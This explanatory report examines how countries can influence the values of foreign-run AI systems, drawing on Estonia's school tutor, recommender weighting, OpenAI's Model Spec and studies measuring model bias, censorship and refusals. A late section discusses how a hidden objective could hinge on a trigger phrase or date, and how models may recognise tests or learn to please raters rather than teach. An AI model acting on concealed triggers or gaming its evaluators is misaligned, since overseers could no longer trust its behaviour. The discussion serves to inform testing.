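# How Far a Country Can Choose the Objectives and Values of AI Systems Run by Foreign Companies

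## What a country would be choosing, and where it is decided

Few countries have a company that can build a leading chatbot or a worldwide video platform. People in other countries use AI systems that foreign companies, most of them American or Chinese, train, host and update. Those companies decide what their systems try to achieve and how they handle disputed subjects. When officials ask how far a government can share in these decisions, they usually call the issue "AI sovereignty".

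In Estonia, for example, the Ministry of Education and Research leads a programme called AI Leap, which gives upper secondary pupils a learning app that runs on ChatGPT Edu, the education version of the American company OpenAI's chatbot. By the spring of 2026, the programme had reached nearly all of the country's 154 upper secondary schools, with about 20,000 pupils and 4,900 teachers taking part, according to GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*. In November 2026 Eurydice, the European Union's information network on education, reported that the programme was expanding across general and vocational schools.

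In Estonia, researchers at the University of Tartu worked with OpenAI so that the app would ask pupils questions instead of giving them answers. Ivo Visak, who heads the foundation behind AI Leap, has also pressed the foundation's partners for safety advice that gives pupils in trouble the local emergency number, 112, instead of 911.

But pupils also ask about history, religion and politics, and OpenAI has already decided much of how its models should answer. Its published Model Spec sets out how the models should behave, and the October 2025 version gives sample questions with answers OpenAI approves and answers it rejects (OpenAI, 2025). Asked about Tiananmen Square, the model should describe the 1989 protests and massacre and mention that China censors the subject. OpenAI rejects an answer that talks about the square's cultural significance instead. Asked about the jirga, a council of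 elders in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan, the model should explain why communities value it and what critics object to. OpenAI rejects an answer that recommends modern courts instead, calling it judgmental. Asked whether it is all right to celebrate Independence Day, the model should warmly say yes, without lecturing on the nation's failings. Questions about religion fall under the same general default, which is to give a balanced answer from what OpenAI calls an objective point of view.

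Many Estonian parents would agree with all of these choices, but an Afghan lawyer who wants courts to replace jirgas might not. OpenAI made the choices for both of them, and for school systems in other countries too. OpenAI (2026) lists Greece, Slovakia, Kazakhstan, Jordan and the United Arab Emirates among the countries in its education programme. El Salvador is using a different supplier, Elon Musk's AI company xAI. xAI (2025) announced a plan to put its chatbot Grok into more than 5,000 public schools there over two years, so pupils would get xAI's choices instead of the OpenAI choices that Estonian pupils get.

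### The terms

A provider is a company that trains or runs an AI system. Its home country is the country whose government has legal authority over the provider. The host country is where people use the system, and its government wants a say in how the system behaves. In the Estonian case, the provider is OpenAI, the home country is the United States and the host country is Estonia. The model behind the school app is a foreign-operated system because people in Estonia use it while a company based elsewhere runs and updates it.

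A host country might want to choose an AI system's objective, its embedded values, or both. An objective, or optimisation target, is the measurable quantity that training or tuning is meant to increase, such as the minutes people spend watching or the rating an answer receives. Embedded values are the priorities and judgements that show in a system's behaviour, whether or not anyone wrote them down. An engineer can state an objective in a line of code, but an observer has to infer embedded values from a large number of answers or rankings. Embedded values can also be a by-product of the objective. For example, a video platform may have watch time as its only objective and no policy on how families should treat each other, but if family quarrels hold viewers longer than reconciliations, its users will see a lot of quarrels.

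### Values are separate from data, chips and hosting

Much of the public argument over AI sovereignty is about where data is stored, who owns the data centres and who made the chips. Control over these is worth having, but a country can have it without control over the values of AI systems, or the reverse.

Estonia has a good deal of control over data. Visak told GovInsider that all data movements stay within Europe and that a recent law treats pupils' exchanges with AI systems as private correspondence, which teachers cannot read without the pupil's explicit consent. These controls do not affect the content of the answers. The answer about the jirga would be the same even if OpenAI moved the whole service to a building in Tallinn under Estonian guard.

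The United Arab Emirates is closer to the opposite position. *Sovereign AI in 2025* (Dale, 2025) describes how the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi has trained its own family of language models, Falcon, including one for Arabic. The Emirati company G42 launched another Arabic model, developed with the chip company Cerebras Systems. Engineers working for Emirati institutions can therefore decide what these models are trained on and how they respond. But G42's applications run on Microsoft's cloud, and the country's huge planned computing campus depends on chips from Nvidia, the American firm that dominates the market.

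The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures Nvidia's chips, which gives Taiwan an important place in the AI supply chain but no say over the answers that models running on those chips give about Taiwan. Taiwan is developing its own language model, Taide, to counter Chinese influence.

Even control over computing has several parts. *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, distinguishes where a data centre is from the nationality of its owner and of the company that made its chips. An American company's data centre in Spain, full of Nvidia chips, is Spanish only by location. Control over computing has little to do with who chooses a model's values, but it affects how long the choice lasts, because a country that depends on foreign machines can lose the use of a model whose values it chose itself.

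### Where the objective enters a recommender system

A recommender system is software that ranks posts, videos or products for each user. Its objective is unusually easy to see, because much of it fits into a formula. A simplified version for a video platform looks like this:

score = w1 · p(reply) + w2 · p(long watch)

Here p(reply) is the system's estimate of the probability that this user will reply to the item, and p(long watch) is its estimate of the probability that the user will watch it for a long time. The weights w1 and w2 determine how much each behaviour counts. The platform scores every candidate item and shows the highest-scoring items first.

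Take two items. For a given user, item A has a 0.20 chance of drawing a reply and a 0.10 chance of a long watch. Item B has chances of 0.05 and 0.30. With w1 = 2 and w2 = 1, the scores are:

- A: 2 × 0.20 + 1 × 0.10 = 0.50
- B: 2 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.30 = 0.40

Item A comes first. Now swap the weights, so that w1 = 1 and w2 = 2:

- A: 1 × 0.20 + 2 × 0.10 = 0.40
- B: 1 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.30 = 0.65

Item B comes first by a wide margin, though the items and the user are the same. Only the ratio of the weights matters, since multiplying both by ten would not change the order. A outranks B when 0.15 · w1 is greater than 0.20 · w2, or when w1 is more than four thirds of w2. If A is a politician's provocation and B is a long documentary, an engineer who raises the ratio of w1 to w2 from 1.3 to 1.4 changes what this user sees first. A regulator who reads only the platform's published content rules would not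 see the change.

Before anyone can set the weights, which are the visible part of the choice, someone has to decide which behaviours the system will predict. An education ministry might want a third term for the probability that a pupil learns something from the video. The platform could add one only if somebody collected evidence of learning, such as quiz results, to train the system on. Platforms can record replies and viewing time without asking anybody, so these tend to end up in formulas. Before scoring, the platform also removes some items from the pool of candidates. National laws on illegal content typically apply at this step. They can require the platform to remove an item, but the formula still determines the order of the rest.

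Users also influence this, though less than it may seem. Their past behaviour shapes the probabilities, but the provider sets the weights and so decides which parts of that behaviour to treat as a preference.

### Where objectives and values enter a language model

A chatbot's values come from a series of stages, from the first training run to the latest update, and no single formula contains them.

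A language model is first trained to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection that the provider has assembled. Assumptions common in that collection, about marriage, the state or the last war, affect how the model is likely to continue a sentence. Estonian has only about a million speakers, so much of what a model learns about Estonia may well come from foreigners writing in other languages. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which built the SEA-LION model for Southeast Asian languages, has complained of "a very particular West Coast American bias" in Western models. Ray (2025), in *Sovereign remedies*, an Atlantic Council brief, quotes the remark as typical of the concern with culture in this debate. Teo's organisation offers an alternative to those models, and this opinion needs measurements to support it. A host country can contribute at this stage by supplying material and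 expertise. AI Leap, for example, works with the Estonian Language Institute to improve the performance and cultural accuracy of the models it uses.

The provider then does post-training, further training that shapes how the model answers and what it refuses. People, or other models applying written criteria, rate the answers, and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. The rating is an objective in the strict sense, like the weighted score in a recommender. If the raters prefer an answer on a border dispute that sets out both countries' claims to one that gives the official position of the pupil's own government, the model will learn to set out both claims, and it will do so in every country where the provider sells it.

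Providers can also promise to leave certain objectives out. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) cites the company's commitment to optimise answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that does the user no good. However, OpenAI concedes that post-training can inadvertently teach behaviour that conflicts with the company's own rules, and that a model may apply what it learned to new situations in ways nobody intended. Some of a model's values are therefore ones nobody chose, and a government that persuaded a provider to adopt its preferences could still end up with a model that follows them unevenly.

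The behaviour specification is the provider's written statement of how its models should behave. OpenAI's is the Model Spec; its competitor Anthropic calls its own a constitution. The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority:

1. Root rules, which come only from the Model Spec and which nobody can override in a conversation.
2. System rules, which only OpenAI can set but which it may vary, for instance by the age of the user.
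3. Developer instructions, from whoever builds an application on the model.
4. User instructions, from the person typing.
5. Guidelines, which are weak defaults that give way even to hints from the context.

A ministry that builds a school app on the model gives instructions at the third level, where it has real latitude. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model argues against the policy when a user asks for its view. OpenAI notes that the user may not know about the instruction. The ministry cannot change the first two levels, which OpenAI sets through an internal process. Anyone at the company may propose a change, and a group from several departments approves the final text.

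OpenAI acknowledges that the text involves moral choices. In its account of the process, the company writes that where ethics and values are concerned, "intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make". The October 2025 version opens with three goals, one of which is to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational harm so that it can keep operating. An education ministry drafting its own charter for a tutor would have no reason to include that goal. The model does not take the three goals as direct instructions, but OpenAI uses them to settle ambiguities in the rules.

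A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Editing it is the quickest way to change a model's politics because it requires no retraining. In May 2025, xAI's Grok began making statements about alleged violence against white people in South Africa. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI blamed an "unauthorized" change to the system prompt early on 14 May. The company had given a similar explanation after an incident that February. Seven months after the May incident, it announced the programme for Salvadoran schools. Customers can also write standing instructions, and AI Leap's team refines the ones in its app. But the provider may add its own instructions on top of these, and OpenAI states that developers may not know such messages exist.

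Providers can run output filters, separate software that checks a model's answer before the user sees it and blocks or replaces it. A provider can switch on a filter for one country without changing the model, so filters are the obvious way to comply with a national ban. However, a filter that suppresses answers about a royal family does not make the model better informed about it. Providers also limit national variation. OpenAI's rules in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) allow localisation (adapting a model to one country's language, law and customs) to change the tone of an answer but not the balance of facts in it.

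Updates can reopen everything above. On 29 October 2026, about two months into the Estonian school year, OpenAI published a new Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes its reorganisation around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the old and new texts similar in philosophy and practice. The absolute prohibitions had not changed, and the order of authority had not changed fundamentally. But OpenAI had cut back the sections "Love humanity" and "Be curious", which it presented as retiring style guidance. Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity is not a matter of style, and a teacher might say the same about curiosity in a tutor. OpenAI adds that its models do not yet fully reflect the document, so a school cannot tell from the publication date when, or whether, its app's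 behaviour will change.

### Who holds each control point

The table describes the usual situation for a commercial system that a provider runs from abroad. Several rows are different for open-weight models, whose learned parameters anyone can download and alter.

| Control point | What someone decides there | Normal holder | Who else has influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender: signals | Which behaviours the system predicts | Provider | Host country, if it legislates on ranking |
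| Recommender: weights | How much each behaviour counts | Provider | User, through whatever settings the provider offers |
| Recommender: candidate pool | Which items can appear at all | Provider | Host and home country, through laws on illegal content |
| Training text | What the model learns from | Provider | Host country, by supplying text; home country, through law |
| Post-training | Which answers earn a high rating | Provider | User, where the provider collects feedback |
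| Behaviour specification | Rules, defaults and their order of authority | Provider | Home country, through law; the public, through comments |
| System prompt, provider's layer | Standing instructions for the whole service | Provider | Seldom anyone |
| System prompt, customer's layer | Standing instructions for one application | Host country, if a public body is the customer | Provider, whose rules take precedence |
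| Output filters | Which answers never reach the user | Provider | Host and home country, through bans |
| User's instructions | Viewpoint, tone and task in one conversation | User | Provider and customer, whose rules take precedence |
| Updates | When any of the above changes | Provider | Home country, through law; host country, through contract |

The provider is the normal holder in nine of the eleven rows. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI describes much the same arrangement, in which the company writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains models to respect them, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work subject to both.

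No row lists the home country as the normal holder, although much of the political worry concerns Washington and Beijing, because the home country exercises its power through the provider. It can pass a law that binds the company's staff and assets directly, and if the company complies by changing the model itself, the change reaches every host country. OpenAI can publish a sample answer about Tiananmen Square as a worldwide default, but a provider whose home government censors the subject would have trouble doing so, and its foreign customers would receive that government's preference along with the product. A host country is less able to enforce its law when the company keeps its engineers and servers elsewhere. Data protection is a partial exception. Ray notes that the European Union and India both have data laws that apply to processing outside their borders.

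The table also leaves out the choice of supplier, which the host country makes before any of these points matter. At the launch of AI Leap, the Estonian Ministry of Education and Research said in *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative* that negotiations had begun with both OpenAI and Anthropic, and the app now runs on OpenAI's model. The two firms offer different values. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution, and thinks that the October revision, if anything, widened the gap. Choosing a supplier is therefore a choice about values, though a coarse one, because the ministry picks a whole package, which the company can later revise.

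### Hard and soft sovereignty

People who want more control than this often call for "sovereign AI". Dale says the idea gained ground around 2020 in European debates on digital sovereignty, and credits Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, with making it famous, beginning with an earnings call in November 2023. The idea was already circulating by then. Ray points to a volume on AI sovereignty that a coalition launched in October 2023 at a United Nations forum on internet governance in Kyoto, and Srivastava and Bullock (2024), in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, quote an Indian declaration from 2023 that "we must have our own sovereign AI". In February 2024 Huang told the World Governments Summit in Dubai that every country needs sovereign AI, and the phrase entered general use.

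Huang, Nvidia's chief, had a commercial interest in sovereign AI. When he later criticised Britain for lacking its own AI infrastructure, Dale observed that such infrastructure would consist largely of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's definition of sovereign AI suits that business. It covers a nation producing AI with "its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks" and leaves out what the AI should value. Governments often mean something else by the term. A French state commission warned in 2024 that weak control of the technology limits the country's ability to make choices in line with its values and interests. Ray argues that sovereign AI adds "value alignment", meaning alignment with a country's political and constitutional values, to the older idea of data sovereignty. A finance ministry that has paid for a national data centre has bought the place where a model runs, though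 it may believe it has bought value alignment too.

Stanford HAI separates a "harder" notion of AI sovereignty from a "softer" one. The harder notion is self-sufficiency, where every layer of the technology, from chips to applications, comes from within the country. Dale judges that China is arguably the only sovereign AI nation by that standard, with the United States close enough in practice because of its influence over the foreign firms it relies on. Most other countries can't afford self-sufficiency. Under the softer notion, a government accepts that it depends on foreign suppliers but tries to keep room to decide, through some strategic control and regulatory leverage over that dependence. Stanford HAI warns that this version can create a false sense of security while the vendors remain in the stronger position.

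Srivastava and Bullock make a related distinction between sovereignty over AI, where a state asserts its authority against the technology companies, and sovereignty through AI, where it builds its own competence by working with them. Estonia does some of each. It has a privacy law for pupils' chats and a joint project with OpenAI to reshape the tutor. It has almost no AI sovereignty in its schools under the hard notion, because the model is American, but it has some under the soft notion, because it chose the supplier, writes part of the prompt, and decides who may read what the pupils type.

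## Measuring the values a foreign system carries

South Korea calls the sea off its east coast the East Sea. Japan calls it the Sea of Japan, and so does ChatGPT, according to a column by Catherine Thorbecke in the Taipei Times. The UN Secretariat often uses "Sea of Japan" too, though the Republic of Korea (2025), in a statement on geographical names at the United Nations, called this an administrative practice with no official standing. A model that learns from UN documents and English-language maps could pick up the name from them, so OpenAI may not have deliberately taken Japan's side.

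A government that prefers another name must first find out which name the model uses, and with a foreign-operated system it can usually examine only the answers. A single answer is not enough, because the model may use a different name in Korean, on the tenth attempt, or when a pupil wants help with an essay on fishing. Researchers therefore ask many times, with planned variations, and compare the answers with outside data, such as a survey of people or a record of votes.

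### Values surveys

One method borrows questions that pollsters have put to people around the world. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, followed a procedure that earlier researchers had used on OpenAI's models:

1. Pick ten questions that people in many countries have answered, such as how important God is in their lives, whether homosexuality can be justified and how proud they are of their nationality.
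2. Average the answers for each country and compress the ten averages into two coordinates, using a technique (principal component analysis) that keeps as much of the difference between countries as two numbers can hold. One coordinate runs from survival to self-expression, the other from traditional to secular-rational values.
3. Put the same questions to the model and accept only a number or a listed option as an answer.
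4. Compute the model's coordinates in the same way and see which countries lie nearby.

One study compared the values expressed by twelve models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers with those of 88 countries. Ten models answered enough questions to be placed on a map of cultural values. All ten, including four Chinese models, fell in its self-expressive half, which fits the Western tilt found in earlier studies.

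Nguyen and Ahmad then checked how much of each answer came from the way they had asked. They repeated one prompt ten times, and they also put every question in 30 wordings that differed in tone and in how they described the respondent. From the results they computed a ratio:

noise-to-signal = (spread across repeats + spread across wordings) / spread between models

Suppose a model's answers to a ten-point question vary by 0.4 points across repeats and by 0.8 across wordings, while the average answers of different models vary by 1.0. The ratio of the first two combined to the third is 1.2, so repeating and rewording the question together change the answer more than switching models does. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 scorable combinations of model and question. A change of tone alone moved one model, Mistral-7B, by 2.4 units on the map, about the distance between some countries.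 On homosexuality, 25 of 29 rewordings changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's answer from the one it gave to the standard wording.

Another problem was that some models refused to answer questions that are among the best for distinguishing cultures. Meta's Llama 3.1 refused those on homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT, a model built for Arabic speakers, refused the one on national pride. A ministry can probably trust such a survey to show the general direction of a model's values, but it shouldn't conclude that one supplier's model is closer to its citizens than another's unless the difference remains when the questions are reworded.

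Nguyen and Ahmad asked all their questions in English. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) describes a broader design that covers 101 questions from the World Values Survey, seven languages and thirteen countries. The design is directly relevant to a ministry that writes its own standing instructions, because it tests whether naming a country in the prompt moves a model's answers towards those that people in that country gave.

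### Votes at the United Nations

Foreign ministries can also compare a model with their country's voting record in the UN General Assembly. Political scientists have long used these votes to estimate which states have similar positions. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, July 2026) added four language models to the record as if they were member states: OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and the chat model of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

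Chupilkin used all 5,555 resolutions that the Assembly adopted in regular sessions from 1946 to 2025 by recorded votes on which states were divided. Each model received the official text of each resolution with its title, date and agenda item. Chupilkin instructed the models to judge the content alone, not to assume that they represented any country, and to reply only with "support", "abstain" or "oppose". Chupilkin collected one answer per model and resolution, and compared the 22,220 answers with 841,403 votes by states.

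He compared them in two ways. The simpler measure, the S-score, codes opposition as −1, abstention as 0 and support as 1:

S = 1 − (sum of squared differences) / (4 × number of shared votes)

In a hypothetical case, a model and a country have four votes in common. They agree on two, the country abstains on a third that the model supports, and they take opposite sides on the fourth. The squared differences are 0, 0, 1 and 4, so S = 1 − 5/16, or about 0.69, where 1 means full agreement.

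The S-score treats every resolution alike, so anyone who votes yes to nearly everything looks similar to every other habitual yes-voter. The second measure, the ideal point, corrects for this. It places each state and model on a line and estimates, for each resolution, how sharply the vote separates one end of the line from the other:

leaning towards yes = (how sharply the resolution divides) × (position on the line) + chance

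Each resolution has two thresholds that determine whether a voter's leaning becomes a no, an abstention or a yes. A resolution that nearly everyone supports barely affects the estimate. Resolutions that recur from year to year put different years on the same scale. One unit is roughly one standard deviation among all the voters, and the United States is far toward one end, at about 2.2. The table gives distances from the five permanent members of the Security Council for 2001 to 2025.

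| Model | Home country | Supported, of all 5,555 | Supported, of 2,104 that the US opposed and China and Russia backed | Nearest permanent member | Distance from US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | United States | 97.3% | 96.1% | Russia (0.25) | 2.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | United States | 88.5% | 83.4% | Russia (0.14) | 2.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | United States | 77.8% | 65.2% | Russia (0.18) | 2.01 |
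| DeepSeek | China | 37.8% | 36.1% | France (0.41) | 1.46 |

The three American models' values are far from those of the United States, and the Chinese model's values are closer to France's than to China's. Chupilkin concludes that a developer's home country is a weak predictor of its model's values, and that governments cannot infer sovereignty from ownership alone.

The "nearest to Russia" result is less alarming than it sounds. One of the 2,104 resolutions, on the right to food, passed by 187 votes to 2 with the United States against, and all four models supported it. Most people who read only its opening clauses on hunger would support it too. Other resolutions combine a widely shared aim, such as ending rural poverty, with terms on trade and technology transfer that the United States rejects. Chupilkin suggests that the models respond to the general principles in the text, while a state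 votes on the whole package with its strategy in mind. His set also contains only resolutions that passed, which makes yes votes more likely. Mexico, for example, supported 92.6 per cent of those it voted on.

Whether Russia is the closest match also depends on the measure. By S-score, the three American models are most similar to China. But they are least similar to the United States on both measures, and DeepSeek's lowest S-score is with China, so the gap between models and their home governments doesn't depend on the measure. Chupilkin also repeated the analysis with an older data set that ends in 2012 and found the same nearest members.

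The study's prompting is a weaker point because it used one English wording and took one answer per resolution. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier test on 5,602 UN votes in which the prompt told models to act as delegates, and a GPT model disagreed with China more markedly than the other models did. The two tests also used different models and a different statistic, so it is unclear how much of the contrast comes from the role. A ministry using a model to draft diplomatic papers would have to test it in that role.

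### How the maker's nationality can still show

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, found that the maker's country influences a model's judgments. They compared each of seven open-weight models (three from Western companies and four from Chinese ones) with its base version, the model before post-training. The models read short stories about two countries. In one story, a military aircraft enters another state's airspace and the defenders shoot it down. The model had to choose which country had acted more justifiably and, separately, which had acted less justifiably. Bladon and Bent swapped the countries' roles and order, and kept the 31 stories for which answers to the two questions were usually consistent.

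Six of the seven base models were close to neutral on China. Post-training moved all three Western models away from China and three of the four Chinese models towards it, so six of the seven shifted towards their maker's side. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 moved furthest, from neutral to odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. An instruction to be as neutral as possible roughly halved the preference. When the countries were invented, Qwen favoured the Chinese-sounding Zhaodong and disfavoured the English-sounding Bretherland.

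With only seven pairs, coin flips would produce a split at least this lopsided one time in eight, and Qwen was the only Chinese model that ended up clearly on China's side. The models were also small, and the stories left out Taiwan and other subjects on which Chinese developers face the most pressure. The result is still compatible with the UN study, because post-training can push a model in its maker's direction and still leave it far from the views of the maker's government, especially if it started far away. Blaming one of two named countries is also a different task from approving a text about hunger.

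### The same question in another language

Officials who test a model only in English may miss what their citizens see. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models, in twelve languages, who had made 21 disputed inventions and discoveries. They ran each prompt five times and collected about 75,900 answers. Alexander Popov, the Russian claimant to the invention of radio, appeared in 85 per cent of answers in Russian and 48 per cent in other languages. The Wright brothers appeared in at least 98 per cent of answers whatever the language. Asking in the language associated with a claimant raised the odds of that name appearing by about 80 per cent. The researchers found little or no language effect for magnetic resonance imaging, which they included as a control because its main claimants are all associated with English.

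The wording of the question also mattered, as 11.2 per cent of answers gave a single inventor as settled fact when the question named no one, compared with 3.1 per cent when it named two rivals. A fair test of the sea's name would therefore include an open question and one that offers both names in alternating order, each in Korean, Japanese, English and the language of a country outside the dispute.

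South Korea's National Intelligence Service ran a small test of this kind on DeepSeek. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Kimchi Origin*, the service asked whether China's Northeast Project, a research programme that many Koreans accuse of claiming their ancient kingdoms, was legitimate. DeepSeek answered in Korean that there were various perspectives, but in English and Chinese it called the project a legitimate initiative. The service also said that ChatGPT gives the same answer in every language. That may be true for the questions it tried, but Guey's much larger sample casts doubt on it as a general rule.

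Language only partly explains a model's answers. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (Kim and Kim, 2025) tested five older models on plain facts and on four East Asian disputes, including the one over the islands that Korea calls Dokdo and Japan calls Takeshima. Answers about facts mostly followed the language of the question, but on the disputes the model's training background influenced answers more than language did, particularly when its home country was a party.

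The language effect can also bring in the views of a government that neither made the model nor bought it. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, studied 37 countries that are home to most speakers of their main language. Commercial models, including ChatGPT and Claude, described governments more favourably in the languages of countries with little press freedom. To trace the cause, the researchers searched a public collection of training text and found that 1.64 per cent of its Chinese documents overlapped heavily with material the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They then trained an open model further on 6,400 scripted news articles. In almost 80 per cent of comparisons, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than before the extra training.

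Waight and colleagues trace political leanings to the first stage of training, while Bladon and Bent found most base models neutral and attribute the leanings to post-training. The answer affects whether a host country should offer the provider better texts or ask for different ratings in post-training. Both may be partly right. Waight and colleagues measured how favorably a model describes leaders and institutions, while Bladon and Bent used forced choices, which they concede may have missed leanings in the base models.

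### Refusals, evasions and inventions

Some values show in what a model declines to say. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and 2025, generally in 100 separate conversations each. They drew the questions from events censored on Chinese social media, human rights reports and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek about 36, Ernie Bot 32 and ChatGLM 10. None of the American models refused more than 3 per cent of the time.

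Counting refusals does not capture inaccurate or incomplete answers, which a pupil may not notice. Pan and Xu found that about 22 per cent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the non-Chinese models they checked for accuracy. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. Another answer, on internet censorship, described the government as managing the internet in accordance with the law but omitted the Great Firewall.

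A model may also refuse or make mistakes because it is weak, so the tester needs a comparison. Pan and Xu used 30 less sensitive questions on Chinese politics and found that the gap between Chinese and other models shrank. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested each of ten models with the same request set in China and in a foreign democracy or an invented country. Chinese-developed models refused far more often when the setting was China. They also refused requests to mobilise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the mobilisation was peaceful and supported the government. General caution would not produce this pattern, which fits political scientists' finding that Chinese censorship targets collective action more than criticism.

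The same design would work on any provider. A tester could ask an American model to help organise a boycott of an American company, then of a French company, and count the refusals in each case.

### From answers to conduct

Most of these tests record a model's answers when someone asks for its views, but people rarely use a school tutor that way. In May 2026, The Asia Business Daily's *"Sea of Japan" Before "East Sea"?* reported complaints that Google's weather service showed "Sea of Japan" as the main label even to users in the South Korean city of Changwon who had asked about the weather.

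Making a test even slightly more like ordinary use can change its result. When Bladon and Bent let their models write a sentence or two of reasoning before choosing, Qwen's choices were split almost evenly for and against China, although the underlying probabilities still favoured China. Answers from Google's Gemma were much more hostile to China than in the forced choice. To measure conduct directly, an education ministry could have the tutor mark pairs of essays that are identical except for the name of the sea. If the marks differ, the model has a preference that affects pupils, whatever it replies when asked about the dispute.

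Models may also recognise a test. A question that asks for a number on a ten-point scale looks like a survey, and the model's training data probably included the survey and papers about it. If post-training rewarded careful answers to such questions, the survey measures how well the model learned to give them. Testers can hide their questions in ordinary work, as in the essay example, but they can't be certain that the model hasn't recognised the test.

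Results also go out of date. Nguyen and Ahmad warn that providers can update a hosted model without notice, though they looked for such a change during their study and saw none. Differences between one company's models can still be large. Their survey put GPT-4o and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini about three map units apart, further than any change of tone moved a model. A provider that switched a school app from one to the other could change the app's apparent values more than a change of supplier would. Messing, one of Waight's co-authors, reran part of their work on newer models and found that they completed phrases from Chinese state media at substantially higher rates than the models of 2023 and 2024 had. The American models in the UN study date from 2025, and their makers have since released successors. A government that relies on such measurements has to keep a fixed set of questions, record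 the exact model version and repeat the test after every update.

### Why outside testing cannot rule out a hidden objective

Suppose testers put 3,000 randomly chosen questions from pupils to a tutor and find no slanted answers. By a standard statistical rule, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 3 in 3,000, or 0.1 per cent. If Estonia's 20,000 participating pupils each ask ten questions a day, the tutor could still give up to 200 slanted answers a day.

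The rule also holds only if the test questions resemble the real ones. Someone who wanted to hide an objective would make it depend on a condition that testers are unlikely to reproduce, such as a date, an election in a particular country or a certain phrase. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^24 six-word phrases, too many for any tester to try.

An AI system can have a hidden objective without anyone intending to hide it. An AI tutor trained to teach well and one trained to earn high ratings will give the same answers wherever raters can recognise good teaching. Their answers differ only where raters are easy to fool, and a tester who is fooled in the same way won't notice the difference. Outsiders have even less evidence about recommender systems. In the earlier example, someone who sees the provocation ranked above the documentary can infer something about the formula only if they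 know the predicted probabilities, which the platform doesn't disclose.

Access to the weights, the model's learned parameters, would let testers freeze one version, query it without the provider watching and read the exact probability of each possible answer. If they also had the base version, they could see what post-training had changed, as Bladon and Bent did. Testers could also use the weights to train probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes can detect deception that a model does not put into words, in tests that included questions censored in China. But nobody can yet read a complete list of objectives out of a model's parameters, and a probe finds only the kind of thing it was trained to find. The weights also don't include the provider's output filters or system prompt.

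Training records would answer other questions. Bladon and Bent had the weights of all their models but could not tell whether Alibaba had intended Qwen's preference or produced it accidentally while training for something else, because companies disclose too little about post-training. The instructions to raters and a sample of highly rated answers might settle that. Waight and colleagues did not know what text the commercial models had learned from, so they gave the models the first half of distinctive state-media phrases and counted how often the models completed them. Training records would have let them check for the phrases directly. Even then, testers would need proof that the records were complete and belonged to the model that the public uses. Providers rarely open any of this to a foreign government unless a law or contract obliges them to.

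### Who can do the testing

Cost is a small obstacle. Chupilkin worked alone and without a grant, and Bladon and Bent ran their models on a single consumer graphics card. A university or a national statistics office could do either study, and a statistics office may already hold the survey data needed for comparison. Britain's AI Security Institute, the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the European Union's AI Office have specialist staff, though they focus mainly on safety and security. For most countries the harder part is deciding what counts as a good answer, and the bodies that can decide this, such as language institutes, foreign ministries and school authorities, are seldom technical.

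Curricula are a useful starting point because a public body has already debated their wording. *From National Curricula to Cultural Awareness* (2026) describes a method for turning South Korean curriculum standards into questions and model answers. When the answers are revised, "East Sea" must appear wherever "Sea of Japan" does. An education ministry could check a foreign AI tutor's answers against the same rule every week.

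China has gone furthest in official testing. Pan and Xu report that companies there must pass a security assessment before releasing certain AI services to the public, and that teams from the Cyberspace Administration of China check that models respond appropriately to politically sensitive questions. The agency can fine or shut down companies that fail to comply. Testers in a host country can ask similar questions, but the foreign provider is under another government's authority.

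## What providers let a government change

A host government that dislikes what it has measured in a foreign model can't order the provider's engineers to retrain it, but it can ask for a version adapted to its country. The best-known American chatbots run on closed models, whose learned parameters the provider does not release. A government therefore has to negotiate any deeper change with the provider, which has usually decided in advance what it will negotiate.

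In May 2025, OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme offering governments data centres in their own countries, a national start-up fund and a ChatGPT customised for their citizens (OpenAI, 2025). Partner countries would in turn invest in Stargate, the company's data-centre project. OpenAI planned ten projects with countries or regions in the first phase. It said it would coordinate the programme with the US government, so a country that wants its own ChatGPT is also dealing, at least indirectly, with that government.

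### How a provider localises a closed model

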